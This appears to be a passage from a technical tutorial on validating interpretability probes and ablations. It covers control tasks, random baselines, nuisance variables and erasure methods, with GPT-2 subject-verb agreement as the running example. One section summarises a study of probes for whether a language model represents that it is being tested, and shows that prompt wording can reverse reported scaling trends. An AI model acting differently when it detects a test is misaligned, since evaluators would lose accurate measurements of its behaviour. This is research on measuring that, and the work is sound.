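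We can apply the same method to the agreement circuit by giving every noun a random label, "red" or "blue", and training a probe on the circuit's output to predict the subject's label. If this probe does well, the output still identifies the noun, so a probe for singular and plural could be relying on a memorised list of nouns. It also helps to test the singular/plural probe on nouns that were absent from its training data, since it can't have memorised their labels.

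Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, accept the need for a baseline but object to using control tasks as one. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best model for the control task therefore only memorises each word's tag, which makes the task a poor imitation of the real problem.

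*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. This gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although it was the most selective in the paper's other tests. The paper questions the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone. This seems right, since randomly assigned tags are easier to learn from activations that identify each word clearly. A low selectivity score may therefore reflect the network as well as the probe.

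Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose an alternative that combines accuracy and effort in one number, the length of the shortest message that would convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message is longer when extracting the property takes a complicated probe. Voita and Titov argue that this measure removes the need to tune each probe for selectivity.

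A control is often most useful when it tests a specific alternative explanation for a probe's success. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when patched in. States from early in the reasoning do so more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the relationship between position and label but removes any other relationship between the states and their labels. The real probes beat this second control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. For agreement, the equivalent control would shuffle the labels among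 prompts that share a sentence pattern and a distractor.

### Other baselines

A control task changes the labels. Three other baselines keep the labels and change where the vectors come from.

Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word embeddings through a network with random weights and trained a linear probe on the output. The probe's accuracy was 96.3%, almost the same as on ELMo's trained second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6, against 31.4 for the trained layer. Accuracy alone would suggest that training had added nothing to that layer.

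This baseline is especially important for masks, because pruning can find a useful subnetwork even among random weights. Cao and colleagues reset BERT's encoder to random weights, keeping only the trained word embeddings, and searched again. For parts of speech, the mask still reached 87.5%, against 93.4% in the trained model. The gap was much wider for dependency parsing, which relies more on context, at 54.3% against 86.9%. A researcher who uses circuit probing should therefore repeat the whole search on an untrained copy of the network, not just the final classification.

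Probes on a circuit's output can be compared with probes on the same number of random components. *RECAP* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, identifies ten attention heads that account for much of the model's attention back to the image. Linear probes on these heads' outputs predicted whether the next 20 tokens would be correct, with an AUROC of at least 0.66. Probes on ten random heads reached at most 0.55. The probes on the identified heads were only modestly accurate, but the difference is real. *RECAP* selected those heads by their attention patterns, without using the probe's labels.

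Probes can also do almost as well outside a circuit as inside it. Van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, studied a transformer that takes in numerical data and writes an equation to fit it. They used patching to find 28 circuits for operators such as sine and logarithm, then sampled ten components from inside each circuit and ten from outside it. They trained small probes on each component to predict whether the equation contained the circuit's operator. For one sine circuit, the average accuracy was 94% inside and 93% outside. The largest gap was for the logarithm, at 96% against 88%. Only two of the 28 comparisons were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would be expected to produce one or two.

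Without the comparison to the complement, 94% would have looked like good support for the circuit. These circuits are large, covering 40% to 78% of the model. Van Breda and Acar also probed single components instead of each circuit's combined output, so their result doesn't rule out a difference between a whole circuit and its complement.

If a probe predicts a property as well from the circuit's input as from what the circuit adds to the residual stream, the circuit may only be passing the property on. For an attention circuit, the input includes other token positions. Lepori and colleagues found that a noun's own grammatical number is available from the first layer's MLP onwards, so at most the layer 6 circuit brings the right noun's number to the last token. The fair comparison is with the residual stream at the last token just before layer 6, where their linear probes could already decode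 the number. This counts against the claim that the circuit computes the number there, but a probe cannot settle whether it does.

### What a passed probe licenses

If the agreement circuit passes all of this, the researcher can write (the numbers here are invented): "On new prompts with one or two distractors, a linear classifier predicts the subject's number with 94% accuracy from the vector this circuit adds at the last token. It scores 58% on a control labelling, and 63% when trained on random sets of neurons of the same size." Readers need the prompts, the position, the type of probe and the baselines to interpret the 94%.

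A successful probe does not show that the network uses the vector. In GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of the same model, Lepori and colleagues again found circuits that could be probed for the subject's number, but removing them had little effect on agreement.

A good probe score also doesn't identify the component that matters most. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, trained ridge probes on each of the 12 attention heads in the first block of a model that estimates galaxies' redshift, a measure of their distance. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation that a probe predicts. The best head for predicting how spread out a galaxy's light is had an R² of 0.767, against 0.643 for the next best. Yet switching that head off barely changed the redshift estimates, and the head that mattered most for those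 estimates had the lowest R² of the twelve on this property. A probe on all twelve heads together reached 0.891, and one on the eleven heads other than the best still reached 0.771, so the property could still be decoded without the best head.

A failed probe supports even weaker conclusions than a successful one. Barez and colleagues warn against treating low accuracy as proof that a property is absent, because it may be present in a form the probe cannot read. Lepori and colleagues describe a similar limit for circuit probing, which can provide evidence that a network performs a computation but cannot yet show that it does not.

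## Checking that the probe measures the stated property

A probe can predict the subject's number perfectly and still respond to the number of the distractor. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows this with two scores. Let T be 1 when the target property is present and 0 when it is absent, and let N do the same for a nuisance. In the agreement task, T = 1 means that the subject is plural and N = 1 that the distractor is plural. One probe outputs T. The other outputs T + αN, where α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.6 the scores are:

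| Prompt | T | N | T + 0.6N |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinets | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| The keys to the cabinet | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| The key to the cabinets | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| The key to the cabinet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both probes rank every plural subject above every singular one, so both have an AUROC of 100%. But changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" raises the second probe's score by 0.6 and does not change the first probe's score.

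The researcher can tell the two probes apart only by holding the subject's number fixed and checking whether the score varies with the distractor's number. More test prompts would not help, because even prompts where the nouns differ in number (the middle rows of the table) get scores in the right order. A control task would not help either, because it measures how much a probe can memorise.

### Why training produces mixed scores

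Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a mixed score can occur even when the target's own signal is strong enough to classify every example. They assume that some dimensions of the vector depend on the target and the rest do not, and that the target's dimensions alone separate the classes. The probe maximises its margin, the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest training example. If the remaining dimensions also separate the classes correctly among the examples nearest to the ideal boundary, the trained probe will give those dimensions some weight.

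Four invented vectors show why. The first number in each depends on the subject and the second on the distractor, with positive values for plurals:

- plural subject: (1, 1) and (3, −1)
- singular subject: (−1, −1) and (−3, 1)

A probe that reads only the first number classifies all four examples correctly with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both numbers equally does too, with a margin of √2, or about 1.41, so training that maximises the margin yields the mixed probe. Each combination of subject and distractor occurs once, so equal counts alone do not prevent the problem. The nuisance only has to agree with the label among the hardest examples. Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, approaches the same solution if it trains for long enough on separable data.

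Kumar and colleagues' proof covers an idealised case, but later experiments found similar behaviour in ordinary networks. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear probes on an image network for 148 kinds of object, such as horses. For each kind, they collected images that the probe had wrongly flagged and trained a second probe to recognise these images. The second probe for horses therefore had no horses among its positive examples. Even so, the second probes identified the real objects with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The cosine similarity between the directions of the two probes for the same kind of object averaged 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the directions for sinks and toilets. Some of this overlap may be legitimate, because a cow wrongly flagged as a horse does share features with a horse.

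In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied the correlation in the training data directly, using generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Their probes' scores tracked the intended labels about equally well until the correlation reached 0.5, and less well after that. However, a score that tracks its target well can still change with a nuisance property. Klein found substantial nuisance effects in restaurant reviews at a training correlation of only 0.4.

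### How far equally accurate probes differ

Klein trained probes on two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using four pairs of properties, each pairing a target property with a nuisance property. Each probe read the residual stream, averaged over tokens, at one of seven depths. The nuisance agreed with the target in 50%, 70% or 90% of the training texts, where 50% means the two are unrelated.

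There were four main measures:

- Decodability is the AUROC for the target on held-out texts.
- Leakage is how far the score separates the two values of the nuisance among texts with the same target value. It is the distance of that AUROC from 0.5.
- Conflict is the AUROC for the target on only those texts where target and nuisance disagree.
- Nuisance shift is the average change in the score after an edit that alters only the nuisance, divided by the gap between the two target classes' average scores.

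The score T + 0.6N, where T is the stated property and N is the nuisance, gives perfect results on decodability and conflict, but its leakage is 0.5, the maximum, and its nuisance shift is 0.6. The conflict measure becomes informative when the scores are noisy, because the nuisance narrows the gap between the classes on texts where T and N disagree.

People edited the restaurant reviews, and a language model edited the other texts, for instance by swapping the pronouns, first name and gendered nouns in a biography. Two language models then judged whether each edit had left the target unchanged, and Klein kept only the edits that both accepted. The table gives the nuisance shifts for probes trained at 90% agreement whose decodability, measured by AUROC, was statistically equivalent to the best probe's within a margin of 0.01.

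| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Shift, Qwen | Shift, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | .54 to .83 | .25 to .63 |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | .09 to .42 | .11 to .33 |
| Product reviews | Negative opinion | Words such as "not" | .03 to .12 | .02 to .11 |
| Product reviews | Negative opinion | First person | .11 to .22 | .06 to .25 |

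A shift of 1 means the edit moved the score as far as a change of target class would. In some of the Qwen probes, rewriting what a review said about the food moved the "service" score most of the way from one class to the other. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, had a median effect of .01 to .06.

The restaurant figures are the most striking but also the least certain, because only nine Qwen probes met the strict test of equivalence and only 86 of the 210 edits passed both judges. Among the wider group of Qwen probes within 0.01 of the best, the shifts ranged from 0.46 to 0.89 on the accepted edits and from 0.61 to 1.15 on all 210. Filtering the edits therefore changed the size of the effect but barely changed the ranking of the probes.

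Decodability did not indicate which probe to trust. Its rank correlation with the nuisance shift ranged from −.61 to +.38, depending on the setting and the model. Sensitivity to the target didn't help either, because every near-best restaurant probe responded almost fully to edits about the service, regardless of how much it responded to edits about the food.

In the original product reviews, negation was about twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, while the first person was equally common in both. When Klein made both nuisances equally predictive in the training data, the probes absorbed the first person at least as much as negation. The probes therefore absorbed the nuisances because of the correlation in their own training data, and this did not require a natural association in the original reviews.

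Training on uncorrelated data removed most of the systematic effect. Average shifts fell to within .08 of zero in biographies and product reviews, and ranged from .02 to .28 for the near-best Qwen probes in restaurant reviews. Individual restaurant reviews still moved by a median of .25, in directions that partly cancelled out. Klein attributes part of this to the close alignment between the directions for food and service in the model's activations. If a probe becomes insensitive to the nuisance property after training on uncorrelated data, the original training data caused the sensitivity, and if it stays sensitive, the activation vectors themselves may mix the two properties.

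Researchers can also choose a better probe without making any edits. Selecting the ordinary Qwen probe with the best conflict score, instead of the best decodability, reduced the average restaurant shift from .69 to .54. Adding probes that first projected out the nuisance direction reduced it to .34, and the AUROC fell by only .007. Both methods need nuisance labels, so neither protects against a nuisance that nobody thought of.

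### How the prompts determine the probe

The wording of the training prompts can also be a nuisance variable. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes for whether a language model represents that it is being tested. Such a probe is the difference of class means between prompts that announce a test and prompts that resemble ordinary use. Researchers then report how well this direction separates other test prompts from ordinary ones. Two earlier studies disagreed about whether this separation increases or decreases with model size.

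Noël wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to suggest ordinary use, and put the same task text inside each of the 36 possible pairs. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, depending only on the pair. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15, so a researcher could reproduce either study's trend by choosing the wording. Four models are few for a correlation, but each pair's trend reproduced well on separate halves of the test items. Two other model families also showed trends in both directions.

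The directions varied just as much. Two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 when they came from the same wording but different task texts, and 0.3749 when the wordings differed. Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores, and most of the rest came from how each model responded to each wording. Adding test items cannot fix this, because a fair comparison needs more wordings. Noël estimates about nine, and even that assumes the models differ as much as the published scores suggest.

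The test set was also flawed. Its tests were mostly multiple-choice questions, while its ordinary prompts were real requests, and a classifier that only counted words separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993. A direction built with randomly permuted labels, which should carry no information about testing, reached 70% to 116% of the scores published in one of the earlier studies.

An agreement probe trained on 2,000 prompts from one template may measure something specific to that template instead of agreement, because the prompts vary the nouns but not the sentence frame. Researchers should train a separate probe on each of several frames, compare the resulting directions, and report every score instead of an average.

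### Checks for a circuit's probe

It helps to list the nuisance variables before training anything. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), a paper on measuring social concepts from text, recommends this and suggests topic, style and length as candidates. For the agreement circuit, the obvious ones are the distractor's number, the number of the first noun, and a final "s". The following checks test for them in the vector that the circuit adds at the last token.

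| Check | Example | What a pass rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced cells | Equal numbers of prompts for all four combinations of subject and distractor number | The training data rewarded attention to the distractor through a simple correlation |
| Held-out vocabulary | New nouns, including "children" and "bus" | The probe memorised nouns or detects a final "s" |
| Held-out constructions | Train on "The keys to the cabinet", test on "The keys that the guard lost" | The score depends on one sentence frame |
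| Nuisance-only edits | Change "cabinet" to "cabinets" | The score moves with the distractor |
| Paraphrase transfer | Reword to "The cabinet's keys" | The score follows the first noun |

A researcher who uses circuit probing has to balance the prompts for the mask search as well as those for the final classifier. Otherwise the search may select neurons that encode the distractor's number as well as the subject's. The nearest-neighbour classifier needs particular care because, as Lepori and colleagues note, it amounts to a linear classifier defined by its stored vectors. If the stored example with a plural subject has a plural distractor and the one with a singular subject has a singular distractor, the difference between their vectors includes the distractor's number, even if the other prompts are balanced. The two stored prompts should match in everything except the subject's number, and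 the researcher should repeat the test with other pairs.

Results should be reported for each cell, because an overall average can hide failures where the nouns disagree. Kumar and colleagues measure these failures with a spuriousness score, |1 − A/A*|, where A is the probe's accuracy on the cells where target and nuisance disagree, and A* is the accuracy on those cells of a comparison probe trained on data with the nuisance held constant. If the agreement probe scores 72% on those cells and the comparison probe 90%, the spuriousness score is 0.2. A probe with a mixed score like T + 0.6N can still be accurate, so Klein's leakage measure should be reported too.

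**Held-out vocabulary.** In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) used an extreme version of this check, replacing words with invented ones that kept the grammar but had no meaning. They tested two kinds of probe for sentence structure on three language models. For one kind, the share of grammatical links identified correctly fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points. For the other, BERT's lead over a simple baseline shrank by 53%. The probes had evidently relied partly on meaning to predict grammar. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that the models lack grammar, because probes trained on such sentences might have done better.

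Each noun should also appear both as the subject and as the noun after the preposition. "The keys to the cabinet" and "The cabinet for the keys" contain nearly the same words but need different verb forms, so a word-counting classifier should do badly on a set of such prompts. If it does well, the set has a flaw like the one Noël found.

**Held-out patterns.** In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) wrote sentence pairs, following four patterns, in which a mild word changes the moral judgement, such as lying to one's parents "to protect" or "to humiliate" a brother. A probe trained on three of the patterns reached 84.8% accuracy on the fourth, almost the same as on the patterns it was trained on, while a word-counting classifier reached 59.8%. The comparison makes the probe's result convincing because it shows that counting words was not enough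 to reach that accuracy on a new pattern.

Failure is harder to interpret. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, then tested them on negated versions of the statements. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B but passed on all six in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues conclude that the probes are adequate and that the smaller model represents truth inconsistently. However, they set a low bar by counting any AUROC above 50%, which is chance level, as a pass.

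For **nuisance-only edits**, the nuisance shift is calculated by running the network on both versions of each prompt and applying the same fixed probe to the circuit's output. Because increases and decreases can cancel out, the shift should be reported with the average absolute change. It should also be reported with the result of a placebo edit, such as changing "cabinet" to "drawer". These edits are much easier to trust in templates than in rewritten reviews, since replacing one distractor in a template cannot change the subject's number.

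This check differs from training a second probe to predict the distractor's number. The circuit's output could carry both numbers in separate directions, and the second probe would then succeed even though the subject probe ignored the distractor. In that case, the subject probe would still measure the subject's number correctly, but the claim that the circuit computes only that number would be wrong.

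Testing whether a probe transfers to paraphrases also requires keeping it fixed. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues reworded true and false statements with typos, translations and unusual word order, but trained new probes on each reworded set. For one Llama model, the probes' AUROC was at least 96% on the plain statements and fell as the wording became less familiar. Retraining tests whether the model still separates true from false, not whether an existing probe transfers. Running both a fixed and a retrained probe helps explain a failure. If the fixed probe fails on "The cabinet's keys" but a retrained one succeeds, the circuit's output still encodes grammatical number, but in a different form. If both fail, the claim may need to cover a narrower set of prompts.

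All these checks test what the score tracks in the input, not what the network does with that information, as Klein also cautions. Even when a network responds to a vector, a probe's selectivity is a poor predictor of the effect. Mueller and colleagues found features that predicted only one concept, yet changing the activations along them often affected several concepts at once.

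## Removing the circuit: is it necessary, and for what?

A researcher removes the circuit and scores the behaviour again to test whether the network depends on the circuit's output. The size of any drop in score depends on what replaces that output, and a drop on one behaviour doesn't show which other behaviours the network has lost.

### What to put in the circuit's place

**Zero ablation** sets the circuit's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found this noisy in practice. They also object that zero is arbitrary, because later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant. Suppose a head adds nearly the same vector on every prompt, and a later MLP works properly only when that vector is present. Zeroing the head would disrupt the MLP on every prompt, even though the head carries no information about the subject of the sentence.

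**Mean ablation** replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so what the ablation tests depends on the set. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts would preserve the information that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts with three unrelated names. They also computed a separate average for each sentence template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another. For the agreement task, the reference set needs equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, because an average over plural subjects alone would leave a plural signal in place.

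**Resample ablation** replaces the component's output with the output it gives on another prompt, chosen at random. Unlike zero or an average, this is a value the component really produces. The results vary with the prompt chosen, so researchers average over several. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used 15 prompts and found that the results varied substantially between them.

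**Counterfactual ablation** takes the replacement value from a matched prompt with a different right answer. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this interchange ablation in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. The operation is the same as in an interchange intervention, but here the researcher measures only how much of the original behaviour disappears.

| Replacement | What it removes | Question it answers |
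|---|---|---|
| Zero | The whole output, including its constant part | Does the network need any output from this component? |
| Mean | Whatever varies across the reference prompts | Does the behaviour depend on those variations? |
| Resampled | The match between the output and the current prompt | Does the output have to fit this prompt? |
| Counterfactual | The original value of one property | Does the behaviour depend on that property? |

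The resulting scores are not directly comparable. Suppose the circuit is the network's only source for the subject's number, and half the test prompts have plural subjects. Mean ablation would replace the circuit's activations with an average, so the model would favour the same verb form on every prompt and get half of them right. Resampling would supply the right number about half the time, which also gives about 50% accuracy. Counterfactual ablation would always supply the wrong number, so accuracy should approach zero. An accuracy of 50% therefore indicates complete dependence on the circuit under mean ablation, but only partial dependence under counterfactual ablation.

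### Damage from unfamiliar values

Even a resampled value can create a combination of activations that no prompt would produce, because the other components still reflect the original prompt. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) describes one consequence, which arises from layer normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. If an ablation shortens the stream, this number falls, and every remaining contribution has a larger effect on the logits.

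In the simplest case, no later component reads the ablated head's output. The change in the right token's logit is then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

where S′ is the value of S after the ablation. The head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the logit, with everything else held fixed.

Suppose the original logit is 10 and the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5. If S stays the same, the logit falls by 0.5. If S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. If S/S′ is 1.06, it changes by 0.60 − 0.53 = +0.07, so removing a helpful head raises the logit.

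Rushing and Nanda measured this ratio for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even where the head had been helping. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor fixed.

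This is a reason to report accuracy as well as the logit difference. Rescaling the stream multiplies both verbs' logits by roughly the same factor, so by itself it affects the size of the agreement score much more than which verb has the higher logit.

### The agreement circuit in GPT-2

Lepori and colleagues remove a circuit by inverting the mask used to find it, which sets the circuit's neurons to zero and leaves the rest of the block working. This is a form of zero ablation, so the result needs a control for general damage. For the control, they instead remove five random sets of neurons from outside the circuit, one set at a time, each the same size as the circuit.

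Besides the choice between "is" and "are", they tested which reflexive pronoun the model chose after prompts such as "the consultants that the parents loved doubted". They scored "themselves" against "himself" and, separately, against "herself". For each behaviour, they ablated the circuit found in each block and tested the model on new sentences with one or two distractors.

In GPT-2 small, the attention block in layer 6 gave the clearest result for both behaviours. Removing its circuit substantially lowered accuracy on both kinds of sentence, while removing the random sets did not. Lepori and colleagues plot the drops without giving exact figures. Success on two distractors supports their prediction that one circuit serves both sentence patterns.

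They also compared the model's predictions before and after the ablation. Before it, the 15 most likely continuations of "The surgeons behind the dancer" included "were", "are" and "have". Afterwards, "is" was on the list and "are" and "have" were not, but most of the other entries were still the same punctuation marks and function words. The model could evidently still continue a sentence, though a couple of prompts are weak evidence that all its other abilities survived.

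The random sets are a useful but fairly weak control. They have as many neurons as the circuit, but they aren't matched for how strongly those neurons normally affect the residual stream. A stricter control would remove a circuit of the same size that the same search had found for another variable, such as the distractor's number. Five random sets are also too few for a precise comparison, which would need a statistical test.

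The two layer 6 circuits share very few neurons, which suggests that GPT-2 small handles grammatical number separately for verbs and for pronouns, even within one block. But Lepori and colleagues compare only the circuits' neurons. Removing the verb circuit and scoring the model on pronouns, then doing the reverse, would test the separation directly.

Another of their ablations shows how little we learn about a component's job by finding that it is necessary. They searched for a circuit that detects the number of the noun after the preposition, such as "parents" in "the farmer near the parents", and found one in the first MLP of GPT-2 small. Removing it brought subject-verb agreement nearly down to chance, although the search had never used the subject's number as a label. This MLP probably detects the number of any noun at that noun's own position. It and the layer 6 circuit are both necessary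 for agreement, although they do different jobs.

In GPT-2 Medium, the attention block in layer 7 gave similar results for reflexive pronouns. For subject-verb agreement, the search failed, and the attention blocks in layers 7 and 18 showed only small drops. Lepori and colleagues suggest that several circuits may redundantly compute the subject's number.

### Two tasks in one network

Lepori and colleagues tested specificity in the network they had trained on two arithmetic tasks. The network takes three numbers, a, b and c, as input. Task 1 depended on a mod 29 and b mod 31, and task 2 on a mod 29 and c mod 23, so the tasks shared one variable and each had another of its own. Removing the circuit for the shared variable should ruin both tasks, while removing the circuit for one task's own variable should mainly harm that task.

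| Circuit removed | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared variable, found on task 1 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Shared variable, found on task 2 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Task 1's own variable | 3.2% | 28.1% |
| Task 2's own variable | 48% | 4.8% |

A difference in fragility between the tasks can't explain both rows. If Lepori and colleagues had removed only task 1's own variable, the smaller effect on task 2 could have meant only that task 2 is harder to disrupt. But removing task 2's own variable disrupts task 2 more than task 1.

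The separation is still partial. A task that doesn't use the removed variable should be unaffected, but accuracies of 28.1% and 48% show that performance was badly damaged. The result also depends on which weights were removed. Lepori and colleagues ablated weights only in the matrix that produces the queries, keys and values, where the circuits for the two tasks' own variables were mostly distinct. In the matrix that produces the attention block's output, those circuits overlapped almost completely. This is a reasonable way to look for a specialised part, but they chose the matrix after seeing where the circuits differed. The finding would be stronger if it held in a newly trained network with the same matrix chosen in advance.

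A large drop in performance can also mislead. In the a² + b network, which doesn't need b², the supposed circuit for b² failed the nearest-neighbour test, yet removing it destroyed the network's performance. Its neurons evidently did something else that the network needed. Lepori and colleagues say the effect of removing such a circuit is hard to predict. An ablation can therefore support a claim about b² only if there is already evidence that the circuit's output carries b².

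### Removing a concept instead of a component

Researchers can also remove a property from the activations while leaving every component in place. For example, erasing the subject's grammatical number from the whole residual stream tests whether later layers use that information, wherever it came from. Removing a circuit tests only whether the network needs that circuit, because another component may still supply the same information.

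Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, then removed the direction it relied on. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, each activation vector v becomes

v − (v · w)w

where v · w is the component of v along w. Other directions may still predict the property, so they trained a new classifier on the altered vectors and repeated the process until no classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the commonest label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. They applied it to BERT's final vectors and let the model predict words from what was left.

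Their main control removed the same number of random directions. For the results in the table, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and its accuracy before any removal was 94%.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
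| Fine-grained part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet erasing this information didn't harm word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy didn't correlate significantly with how much erasing the property harmed prediction. When Elazar and colleagues hid the target word, erasing phrase boundaries lowered prediction accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points, so whether the network needs this information depends somewhat on the task. The test also covers only the last step of the network. Earlier layers may use phrase boundaries that later ones no longer need.

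The part-of-speech results are convincing because random removal did much less harm. The result for grammatical relations is much weaker, because the procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and removing that many at random was almost as destructive.

A second control gave the model the erased label back and retrained its final layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing property can account for the damage. Accuracy returned to near or above its original level for every property except grammatical relation, where it reached only 73.8%. Elazar and colleagues conclude that erasing grammatical relation also removed some unrelated features. Recovery is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because a retrained layer may learn to work around other losses.

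Lepori and colleagues used a newer method, LEACE, which fits a single transformation to erase everything a linear classifier could use to predict the property. It gave the wrong answer for a² + b. Erasing a² reduced test accuracy to nearly zero at every stage of training, which suggests that the network used a² from the start. Erasing b² also lowered accuracy throughout, though by less at the end of training. The cause is the same lookup from a number to its square that misled the linear probes. Lepori and colleagues conclude that erasing either square requires destroying the input. Erasing b² therefore removes information about b, which the network needs.

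LEACE also failed to show the separation between the two tasks. Whichever variable Lepori and colleagues erased, accuracy on both tasks fell below 5%. When they removed circuits instead, accuracy on the task that didn't use the variable was 28.1% and 48%.

### How complete and how selective an erasure is

These failures raise the question of whether an intervention removed the intended property and left others intact. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both with validation probes, which are classifiers trained separately from the probes that guide the intervention, and on different data. They tested subject-verb agreement in BERT, where the target property was the subject's grammatical number (singular or plural) and the property to leave alone was the number of the noun just before the verb. They trained the validation probes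 on sentences in which these two properties were independent.

Completeness measures how close the target probe's output comes to what the intervention should produce. For a property with k possible values, a perfect erasure should give each value probability 1/k, so

completeness = 1 − [k/(k − 1)] × distance from equal probabilities

The distance is the total variation distance, which for a two-valued property is just the difference in the probability of "plural". If the intervention is supposed to set a particular value instead, completeness is 1 minus the distance from certainty about that value. Selectivity looks at the property that should stay the same:

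selectivity = 1 − (shift in the other probe's output) / (largest possible shift)

Suppose the subject probe still gives "plural" a probability of 0.8 after an attempted erasure. A complete erasure would bring this to 0.5, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. If the distractor probe moves from 0.9 to 0.7, when it could have moved by at most 0.9, selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.9 = 0.78. Canby and colleagues define reliability as the harmonic mean of the two, which is 0.53 here. An intervention that does nothing would be perfectly selective but have low completeness, so its reliability would be low.

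The table gives the results for BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, sets the opposite number | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear, sets the opposite number | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear, sets the opposite number | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear, sets the opposite number | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
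| INLP | Linear, erases number | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, erases number | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method was reliable in every layer. The nonlinear methods, which adjust the activations until a multilayer probe's prediction changes, did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12. Making an intervention stronger generally increased completeness but reduced selectivity.

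The comparison between INLP and AlterRep is the most informative, since both use the same classifiers. INLP deletes the directions the classifiers found, whereas AlterRep moves the activations to the opposite side of the classifiers' boundaries. Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure does badly because no real sentence corresponds to the result. "Boys" can replace "boy", but English has no form of the noun without a number. A validation probe trained on real sentences may therefore give erratic outputs for an erased vector.

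That could make the completeness score unfair to erasure. But BERT's later layers, like the probe, have only received vectors from real sentences, so an erased vector may disrupt them too. If so, the change in behaviour doesn't show what the network would do without the information.

Canby and colleagues also found that more reliable interventions generally had a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb. AlterRep reduced its accuracy from 98.6% to almost zero. Part of this is expected, because a perfect reversal of the subject's number should make BERT choose the wrong verb every time, while a perfect erasure should leave it guessing.

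*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. Its own method, HDMI, achieved perfect completeness and beat AlterRep, FGSM and PGD on reliability in every test set except one of reflexive pronouns.

### Why a responsible circuit can look unnecessary

In the IOI circuit, three Name Mover Heads attend to "Mary" from the last token and copy the name to the output. Wang and colleagues removed all three at once, expecting the behaviour to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had begun to supply the name. They named the eight with the strongest direct influence after the removal Backup Name Mover Heads. In the intact model, four of these already behaved much like Name Movers, while the other four behaved differently, such as by attending to both names equally and copying both.

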